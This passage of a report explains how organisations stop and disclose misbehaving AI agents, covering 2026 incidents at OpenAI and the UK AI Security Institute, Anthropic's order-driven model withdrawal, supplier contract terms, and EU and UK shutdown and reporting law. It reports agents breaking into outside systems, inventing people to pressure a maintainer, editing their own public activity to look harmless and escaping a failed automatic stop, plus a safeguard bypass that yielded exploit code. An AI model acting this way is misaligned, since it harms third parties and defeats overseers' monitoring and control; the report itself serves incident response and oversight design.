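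The shop's best protection against evasion is a control the agent cannot reach. The agent needs permission to issue refunds in Stripe, but not to manage keys. If it could also manage keys, it could replace the one the shop had just revoked.

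## Incidents at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute in 2026: time to stop and time to notify

In 2026, two organisations with far more expertise than a shop had to stop AI agents they were running themselves. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did so about an hour after an alert. In September, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took about two and a half hours to do so after an automatic shutdown failed. Outsiders whose systems the agents had entered sometimes learned of it only months later.

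Most of these incidents happened during training or testing, with weaker safeguards than customers' agents normally have. AISI had switched off some safety filters to measure what the models could do, and OpenAI's tests lacked several of its usual protections. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the tendency of OpenAI's models to attack computer infrastructure in one such test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

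The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often a customer's agent will do something similar. The response times are more relevant, although OpenAI and AISI controlled the agents, did not have to contact a supplier, and could stop a test without interrupting service to shoppers. A shop would need the same time to notice a problem, decide to stop the agent and carry out the stop, and might also have to wait for its supplier.

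### The warnings OpenAI missed

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had already seen warning signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet. It was not supposed to do either. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after agents caused an outage in an internal service. The leaders of that response did not understand the significance of what the agents had been doing. OpenAI removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests.

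By 11 July, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests that day. OpenAI also had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not used them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

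OpenAI accepts that the incident "should never have occurred" and that it handled the early warnings poorly. It promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run (a single session of training or testing) and who can approve a restart. Requiring approval could prevent a premature restart like Salesloft's restart of Drift.

### AISI: an hour to stop, after three days of activity

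On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. They found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real software project on GitHub and had invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused.

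AISI stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to its most capable models. It ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert.

AISI stopped the agents before it knew which runs were at fault. If it had tried to identify those runs first, the agents could have continued for much longer. In the hours and days after the stop, AISI reviewed all 122 runs of the test and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

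The activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI concedes that it relied on general security monitoring, and that a monitor designed to watch the test as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It is now introducing one. AISI found no real-world harm from the activity, but in several cases this depended on a vigilant person, such as the maintainer who rejected the code.

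### The 30-minute rule

After the July break-in, OpenAI connected its monitors to automatic alerts that page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Under OpenAI's rule, uncertainty leads to a pause, and whoever wants the agent to continue has to find evidence to justify that. Without such a rule, an agent may keep running until someone has enough evidence to stop it. The rule also makes the decision easier for a junior employee on the night shift, who might otherwise fear being blamed for a false alarm.

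The rule limits only the time people spend deciding, so it does not help if the switch is faulty. It will also interrupt useful work whenever staff cannot identify a false alarm within half an hour.

A 30-minute limit would be too long for the shop with the refund agent. In the invented timeline at the start, the shop gave the stop order 25 minutes after the alert, so the limit would have changed nothing. At the later example's rate of $240 a minute, 30 minutes of wrong refunds would cost $7,200, and a ten-minute limit would reduce this to $2,400. The shop could also revoke the agent's Stripe key as soon as a serious alert arrives, before investigating.

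### The automatic stop that failed

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training that was not supposed to have internet access began sending queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI had published the 30-minute rule less than four weeks earlier. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the following times.

| Time since the first successful query | What happened |
|---|---|
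| About 12 minutes | A monitor raises an alert |
| About 15 minutes | An employee acknowledges the alert |
| About 2 hours 40 minutes | Staff end the run by hand |

The run should have stopped automatically after the alert but did not. If this alert was among the most severe, the run also went about two hours past the 30-minute limit. For the refund agent, a delay of two and a half hours would cost $36,000.

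An employee who acknowledges an alert could easily assume that the automatic stop has worked. The alert should therefore show whether the agent is still running, and staff should have instructions for stopping it by hand. In the longer term, OpenAI aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems, which would save the time people take to decide.

OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company said it would resume only after confirming that it had fixed the fault and carrying out further simulated attacks on the system. It will not, however, resume training the model involved. This was OpenAI's second pause in less than three months. The first began in late July and lasted two weeks. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents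 probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again.

### When outsiders found out

After an agent is stopped, the people it has affected still need to be told what to check or repair. The dates below come from OpenAI, AISI, a comparison by the law firm Lowenstein, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to Australia's parliament.

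| Who ran the agents | Who was affected | When it happened (2026) | When the operator found out | When it told them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI | Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | From April | After 21 July | 27 July |
| AISI | GitHub and some of its users | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | By 4 August |

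Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, so it could not ask their operator to stop them. OpenAI began stopping its tests on 19 July, connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, and told Hugging Face on 21 July.

Anthropic found its incidents only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 past test runs. It then told the three organisations within six days. According to Lowenstein, none of them had noticed anything. Almost all of the delay therefore came before the review began. A supplier could shorten such delays by reviewing a sample of its agents' records every week.

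On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an earlier incident in which its agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The day before, outside researchers had described roughly 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki. OpenAI promised to publish a framework for reporting such behaviour.

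According to Kahn, OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens of further incidents, including some in which agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users. In its August account, OpenAI said that the July events had not affected customer data. That statement covered only those events, so customers should ask a supplier directly whether any other incident has affected their data.

By late September, OpenAI was warning US government agencies even about incidents that did not appear to have exposed non-public information. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and posted it elsewhere online without instructions to do so. Condon reported that the SEC said no non-public information had been accessed. Warning an organisation before the damage is certain is sensible because it may be able to check records that the agent's operator cannot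 see.

### An email to the Australian government

The Medicare incident began early on 19 June, Australian time, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a Medicare statistics portal without permission. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past training and testing, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September.

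The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. in an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw it at 2:12 p.m. the following day, almost 36 hours later. They confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a security weakness. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI's message was fairly helpful. It described what the agent had reached, reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. OpenAI had taken four weeks to send this warning. Services Australia then took 12 days to ask for details, contacting OpenAI on 22 September, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

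Because of the delay, the government system still had the weakness in September, and someone else could have found and used it after the agent did. A warning in mid-August would have given Services Australia about four more weeks to fix it.

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A two-sentence first notice could have named the portal and the date and asked Services Australia to check its logs. An affected organisation can act on an incomplete warning at once, whatever deadlines the law sets for formal reports.

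A supplier also needs to know whom to warn. A shop could give its supplier a phone number that someone answers at any hour, and require the supplier to keep trying until a person confirms they have received the warning. If the supplier had only the shop's general enquiries address, a warning sent on Friday night might wait until Monday.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach at the UN General Assembly on 23 September. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). He also called the breach "unacceptable" and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

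OpenAI apologised on 28 September. It admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it "should have handled" its response better. Albanese responded that the company had been very constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat. Altman did not attend, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

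The released documents also show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A supplier and a customer can avoid this by agreeing when each will make a public statement, but neither should use the agreement to delay warning others at risk.

### Help with logs, accounts and outside review

Hugging Face did much of its recovery work before it knew that the agents were OpenAI's. It fixed the weaknesses the agents had exploited, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It reported the break-in to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

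Hugging Face also had to work out what the agents had done. Its log held about 17,600 actions, most of which had failed, according to Fortune (2026). It used its own AI agents to reconstruct the order of events from the log and identify which credentials the attackers had touched. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. A supplier could help by arranging in advance for a customer's security staff to use its models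 for this work.

The break-in spread over a weekend. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

In the AISI case, GitHub suspended the account the agent had created. AISI and GitHub also removed material the agent had left on the site and notified the users it had contacted. These steps were necessary even though AISI had already ended every run. During the test, later agents had found and reused accounts left behind by an earlier agent. After stopping an agent, a customer should therefore close any accounts it opened and revoke the credentials it was given.

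After someone challenged its code, the agent had also edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. Lowenstein recommends keeping records that an agent cannot change, and suggests a simple exercise to check them. A company picks one important task an agent performs and tries to establish, from records alone, what instructions the agent had, which credentials it used and whom it contacted. It also checks which of those records would still exist after 90 days. The shop could try this with one day's refunds.

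All three organisations that ran the agents turned to outside reviewers. CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its findings on the Hugging Face break-in. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, separately investigated why the models had misbehaved. METR also reviewed Anthropic's incidents, and AISI planned a METR review too.

An outside review lets those affected check the operator's account, but it may come too late to help with urgent repairs. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, 36 days after it notified Hugging Face. METR and Redwood published their findings the same day. A shop trying to recover mistaken refunds would need its supplier's preliminary findings and logs much sooner.

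## When the supplier stops the service: the withdrawal of Claude Mythos and Fable in June 2026

Most of the incidents so far involved agents that people could not stop quickly enough. A customer can also lose an agent it still needs when the supplier or model provider withdraws the service. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every user within hours of receiving a US government order.

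### Nineteen days without the models

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

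| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| Friday 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | Anthropic receives the order, and disables both models that evening |
| Friday 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
| Tuesday 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| Wednesday 1 July | Anthropic restores access on its own platforms, with AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry to follow |

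The Commerce Department issued the order, a US official confirmed to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its other models kept working.

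Customers had no advance warning. Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled the models late on Friday, so at most about six and a half hours passed between the order and the shutdown. The order arrived when it was already 10:21 p.m. in London.

Press accounts differ on how long the interruption lasted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported two weeks, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported roughly three. The interruption ran for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July, though customers using the models through a cloud platform may have waited longer.

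The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could do the same. It called the order a misunderstanding, although it agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. The administration seems to have wanted a short interruption. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026).

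Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An agent that worked well on 11 June might therefore have behaved differently on 1 July, so customers had good reason to retest their agents before relying on them again.

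The withdrawal probably did less damage than its length suggests. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers can have built essential work around it, and customers could go back to the models they had used the week before. A similar order against a model that companies had relied on for a year would be much more disruptive.

### What suppliers' standard terms allow

Anthropic's contracts already allowed it to stop the service. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* (2026), which covers Cognition's coding agents, and OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement. A newer version of OpenAI's agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), so OpenAI's customers should check the current wording.

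| Supplier | Main grounds for suspension | Notice | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk to the service; breach of its rules; a legal prohibition; a material rise in the cost of providing the service; a vendor cutting off something Anthropic needs | Reasonable efforts to give written notice, with no promise that it will come first | The customer; Anthropic accepts no liability for a suspension |
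| OpenAI (May 2025) | A legal requirement; breach of the agreement; a security emergency | Reasonable efforts to warn beforehand, unless it needs to act sooner | Mostly the customer; OpenAI excludes most indirect losses and is not liable for delays caused by government action |
| Cognition | A credible risk of harm or liability to Cognition; a security risk; illegal use; legal compliance; unpaid bills | Reasonable efforts to warn beforehand, "where practicable" | Mostly the customer; Cognition excludes lost business and interruption, and is not liable for delays caused by government action |

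Anthropic's cost-related ground for suspension is the most surprising because it is unrelated to safety or the law. OpenAI's 2025 terms are the most favorable to customers because they commit the company to reasonable efforts to limit the scope of an emergency suspension and to help restore access once the customer has fixed the problem.

All three suppliers cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over 12 months, with some exceptions. A shop paying $1,000 a month could recover at most $12,000 under such a cap, and the exclusions might reduce that to nothing. Cognition promises to refund unused prepaid fees if it ends the contract because the law forbids the service, but that promise does not cover a temporary suspension.

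None of these terms gives the customer a right to have the supplier stop an agent or one of its functions, and none sets a deadline for doing so. The customer can stop using the service and may have its own technical controls. Anthropic's terms require customers to report a compromised account promptly but set no deadline for Anthropic to act on the report.

The right to end the contract does not replace a right to suspend the agent either. Anthropic lets customers terminate at any time by giving notice. Under the OpenAI and Cognition terms, a customer must usually give the supplier 30 days to fix a breach before terminating because of it. A customer that wants a suspension right has to negotiate a separate clause.

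### Work left unfinished

A supplier may suspend an agent in the middle of a task, whereas a customer stopping its own agent can choose a quiet hour and finish urgent cases first. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a law firm's article published by the British industry group NEPIC, gives the example of an accountancy practice that uses an agent to take on new clients. The agent enters their details in the billing system, runs compliance checks and sends the terms of engagement. The practice might tolerate a few days without the agent, but an interruption of weeks or months could be disastrous.

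If the agent stops halfway through, a client could be left in the billing system without a completed compliance check. An employee who sees the billing record might assume the agent had finished, so the practice needs a record of completed steps that staff can read while the agent is unavailable.

The refund agent could likewise stop after approving some refunds but before asking Stripe to pay them, while requests already queued still went through. As after any other stop, the shop would need to check Stripe's records before employees took over the open cases.

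The shop may also have too few people. Suppose the agent handles 600 cases a day, and the two employees who remain from the old support team can handle 50 each. The backlog would grow by 500 cases a day and reach 9,500 after 19 days. Temporary staff would help only if someone had kept written instructions and could give them access to the right systems.

The shop still owes shoppers refunds even if its supplier has a valid excuse. Companies that sell AI services can face the same problem. The Californian attorney Sergei Tokmakov warns in his commentary, Terms.Law, that a company may have promised its customers more than its supplier has promised it. He advises matching the two contracts, so that a legal interruption excused in one is excused in the other. NEPIC also suggests checking whether insurance covers interruptions that do not involve a cyberattack.

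### Protections against a government order

No contract can require a supplier to keep providing something that the law forbids. It can require the supplier to help the customer cope.

Notice is the cheapest protection, but it would have helped little on 12 June, because Anthropic could not have promised 30 days' warning of an order that took effect the same evening. A supplier could still agree to phone the customer as soon as it learns of a stop, where the law permits, and to say which services will end and which will continue. An hour's warning might give the shop enough time to finish refunds in progress and put a message on its website.

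A substitute model could keep the agent running. Tokmakov recommends defining the service by what it does, such as classifying messages, rather than by a model's name. If the contract names only Fable 5, the supplier may owe nothing when that model becomes unavailable. He also recommends setting a minimum quality so the supplier can't quietly switch to a much weaker model. Tokmakov considers that this kind of clause was the most valuable one in June because it let businesses change models and keep operating, but he names no business that did so.

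In June, switching to an older Claude model would have worked because the order covered only two models. If an order covered everything Anthropic sold, the substitute would have to come from another company, and even that substitute might fail if the government restricted several US providers at once. Models also respond differently to the same instructions, so the supplier should test the refund procedure on the substitute beforehand, including awkward cases such as a late return with a damaged item.

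NEPIC suggests using older models from the start where they can do the job, because governments are more likely to restrict the newest and most powerful ones. This is sensible advice for a refund agent, but a company that needs the newest model for difficult security work has less choice. NEPIC also notes that hosting the model in the UK would not help, because a foreign company could still connect to the data centre and shut the service down.

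Better nationality checks might make the next suspension narrower. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks. With them, Anthropic could have kept US citizens connected. A British shop would still have lost access, and a US shop might have had to stop its foreign employees from using the agent.

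The right to export data and settings makes it easier to move to another supplier. Tokmakov says it should cover prompts, logs and outputs and survive a suspension. But the export page may be down when the service is, so the shop should regularly save its refund procedure and open cases somewhere the supplier does not control, and check that staff can use the copy. An export does not include the model, so it is not enough to run the agent.

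A manual fallback depends least on anyone else's permission. The shop can let employees issue refunds directly in Stripe, starting with the refunds closest to a deadline. It has to practise this, perhaps by running without the agent for one afternoon every few months. That would show how many cases the staff can handle, but two people would still be slower than the agent.

For longer interruptions, Tokmakov recommends giving customers a right to leave after an agreed number of days, whatever the cause, with a refund of unused prepaid fees. He also suggests stopping fees once a legal interruption passes a certain length. These terms limit what the customer pays for a service it cannot use, but they do not compensate it for sales lost in the meantime.

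### Why suppliers want broad rights, and how customers can answer

Suppliers have good reasons to want to suspend a service without asking customers first. If someone is using an agent to attack other companies, a day's notice gives the attacker another day to continue. A supplier with thousands of customers also cannot negotiate with each of them before obeying a legal order. And if it had to compensate all of them for lost business, it might hesitate to suspend the service when necessary. Salesforce made this kind of suspension in 2025, when it disconnected all Salesloft products as a precaution.

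Customers can accept all of this and still object to how broad the terms are. A rise in the supplier's costs is not an emergency, and the supplier could give notice of it. Suppliers can also suspend accounts by mistake. PulseAugur's *OpenAI suspends user accounts by mistake* reports that OpenAI acknowledged doing this to some users. A customer suspended in error needs a person who can review the decision quickly, especially if the account runs an agent that shoppers are using.

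A fair compromise would let the supplier suspend the service immediately in an emergency or under a legal order. The supplier would have to keep the suspension as narrow as it could, stop charging for the missing service, and explain the reason afterwards as far as the law allows. Large customers may be able to negotiate this, but a small shop on standard terms probably cannot, so its effort is better spent on the fallback.

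### The proposed UK power to order a shutdown

The US government had to use export controls to get Fable 5 withdrawn. Some British politicians want a law specifically for withdrawing AI models. The UK already has export controls that might cover AI, but NEPIC points out that they would not directly stop a British company from using British technology. The EU's AI Act gives authorities some powers to withdraw high-risk systems.

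Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a "last-resort" power for ministers to order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one (Sobel, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Eleven other MPs from several parties supported the proposal. In a Commons debate on 2 June, ten days before the US order, Sobel said that most people would be surprised to learn that no such power existed (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

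A minister could use the power only with reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of important network or information systems, and that this had created a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services. A refund agent that paid the wrong shoppers would fall far short of this threshold.

The amendment includes several safeguards that the June order lacked or that Anthropic did not report. The minister would have to give Parliament the reasons within seven days. Data centres would need secure channels for receiving orders and would have to rehearse carrying them out. Before restarting, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. If ministers intervened directly because they believed an operator was breaking these rules, the operator or provider could ask the High Court to cancel the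 measures or award compensation. The amendment does not mention compensation for customers, so a shop that lost its agent would still depend on its contract.

The Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in a separate amendment, ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported. The government rejected the idea that month. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This objection is fair when an attack comes from abroad, but weaker when the AI system causing the damage runs in a British data centre, because shutting it down could stop the damage.

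The government has since chosen other measures. On 12 October, AI minister Narayan announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A week later, the government tabled its own amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help officials learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Neither account mentions a power to order a shutdown.

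## Legal duties to stop, report and assist: the EU AI Act, DORA and related laws

The main EU laws that apply to AI agents outside trading do not set a time limit in minutes for stopping them. They do set deadlines for reporting incidents, some as short as four hours. One of these laws, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), also requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to secure their suppliers' help in advance. The EU's AI Act will require certain agents to have a stop button, but not before December 2027.

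### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and puts its strictest remaining duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of their purpose. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that already has to meet EU safety rules.

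Suppliers and customers were supposed to start complying with most of these duties on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of them because the technical standards and national enforcement authorities were not ready. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

| Law and duty | Who has the duty | Start date |
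|---|---|---|
| AI Act: stop button, suspension, corrective action (Articles 14, 26 and 20) | Suppliers and customers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act: serious-incident reports (Article 73) | Suppliers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: serious-incident reports (Article 55) | Providers of the most capable models | 2 August 2025 |
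| DORA: incident reports and contract terms | Financial firms | 17 January 2025 |
| GDPR: reports of personal data breaches | Any organisation that handles personal data | 25 May 2018 |
| NIS2: cybersecurity incident reports | Medium and large organisations in important sectors, and some smaller ones | When each country's law takes effect; the EU's deadline was October 2024 |

The Omnibus did not change the reporting duty in Article 73, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that define them. The Act also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. On a literal reading, Article 73 has probably had little practical effect so far.

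Bristows tells companies to map both this duty and the customer's duties under Article 26. That is sensible preparation, though Article 26 will not bind any customer until December 2027.

AI agents may not keep the exemption for older systems for long. According to the Omnibus's preamble, the exemption holds only while a system's design stays unchanged, so a single update that replaces an agent's model or gives it new tools could end it. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

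### Agents outside the high-risk rules

The Act's high-risk duties depend on what an agent is for, not on how much damage it can do. The shop's refund agent is almost certainly not high-risk, because paying refunds is not among the listed purposes. The coding agents that deleted the databases at Replit and PocketOS are not high-risk either, so the duties would not have applied to those deletions even if they had been in force.

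A provision in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also exempts people from the customer's duties when they use AI purely for personal, non-professional purposes. It would probably have covered the Meta researcher whose agent kept deleting her email.

An agent used in a listed field may still be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example if it only does a narrow clerical task. The supplier must document that assessment, and authorities can ask to see it. The Omnibus narrowed the rules further for AI built into products. A feature meant only to assist users or improve efficiency has no safety function, so it will not usually make the system high-risk. Machinery is now handled separately, and the Commission must add similar AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

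A customer can bring an agent within the rules by changing its purpose. If the shop told a general office agent to rank job applicants, the agent could become high-risk. Under Article 25, the shop might then take on the supplier's duties as well as its own.

The Omnibus includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but it creates no separate duty to stop an agent.

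### A stop button and a duty to use it

Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applications, which is a high-risk purpose. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires the supplier to deliver a system that the people overseeing it can interrupt with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For this agent, a safe state might mean that no rejection is left half-finished.

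The stop button has to work for the people assigned to oversee the system, who will normally be the customer's own staff. A supplier whose customers could stop the system only by filing a support ticket would find it hard to argue that it had complied. But Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", and it lets suppliers specify measures for the customer to implement instead of building them in. It also sets no maximum stop time, so a button that took an hour to cut off an agent's access might satisfy one regulator and not another, unless the technical standards settle the question.

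Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the customer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. This addresses cases where, for example, a night-shift worker has the login needed to stop an agent but no permission to use it.

Article 26(5) also requires the customer to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The customer must then inform the supplier or distributor and the authority "without undue delay". These duties would clearly apply if the company's screening agent rejected every applicant who had taken parental leave.

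The wording is imprecise in two places. First, "without undue delay" applies to informing others, and the duty to suspend has no time limit of its own. But it would make little sense to warn a regulator promptly about an agent and let it keep rejecting people. Second, the duty to suspend refers to use in accordance with the instructions, so it is less clear what a customer must do if the danger came from ignoring them. Such a customer should still stop the agent.

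A customer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the supplier first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the supplier, it must take over the supplier's reporting duties. The customer therefore needs an emergency contact at the supplier for legal as well as practical reasons.

Suppliers have a separate duty under Article 20, also in the European Commission's edition of the Act. A supplier that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform its customers. If the system endangers people, the supplier must also investigate the causes immediately, working with the customer that reported the problem.

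This is the closest the Act comes to requiring help for a customer during an incident. It covers investigating the incident but not repairing damaged records or recovering money. It also applies only if there is a breach of the Act or a danger to people, and an agent can make expensive mistakes without either.

Customers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only the logs under their control. With a hosted agent, the supplier may hold all the useful ones. Article 25 requires a high-risk system's supplier and its component providers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the supplier needs to comply. The Omnibus adds fines for breaking this rule. The agreement could help the supplier get answers from a model provider, but the customer is not a party to it.

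### Reporting a serious incident

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly causes death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission, 2025).

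| Incident | Latest time for the supplier's report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law harming people across several countries | 2 days |

These are outer limits. In most cases the supplier must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused, or is reasonably likely to have caused, the incident. The period can start when the customer becomes aware of the incident, so if the customer waits a week to tell the supplier, the supplier might have only eight days left to report.

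Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one. In the Medicare case, OpenAI instead waited four weeks to send Services Australia a detailed account.

After reporting an incident, the supplier must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This should not prevent an emergency stop, because the rule applies to investigations, and cancelling an agent's keys leaves the agent itself unchanged. Replacing the agent's instructions to see whether the fault disappears would be riskier, so the supplier should first save a copy of the old version and tell the authority.

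If another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on the supplier of a system with a listed high-risk purpose, Article 73 requires that supplier to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

The report usually goes to a national authority. If one company makes both the agent and its model, the report normally goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models. For example, a report about a screening agent would normally go to the AI Office if OpenAI built the agent on its own model, but usually to a national authority if a recruitment company built it on OpenAI's model.

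### What the authorities can order

Under the EU AI Act, a national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a serious-incident report. If it finds that a risky system breaks the Act, it can also order the company under Article 79 to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority must provisionally restrict or ban the system.

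Fifteen working days is three weeks, which is too slow to halt an agent during an incident, though the power is useful for getting a dangerous product off the market. It probably would not cover a refund agent, because the Act's preamble, reproduced by the legal database Springlex, applies the procedure to high-risk systems, banned systems, and risky systems that break the transparency rules.

The power has applied since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 79*). But enforcement can begin only where a country has set up its authority, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026).

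The AI Office has the same powers over the systems it supervises. It can also order a company to preserve data and documents, and it can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. But if a national authority asks it to look into a system, the Office has up to four months to say that it will act or explain why it won't.

### Duties on the developers of the largest models

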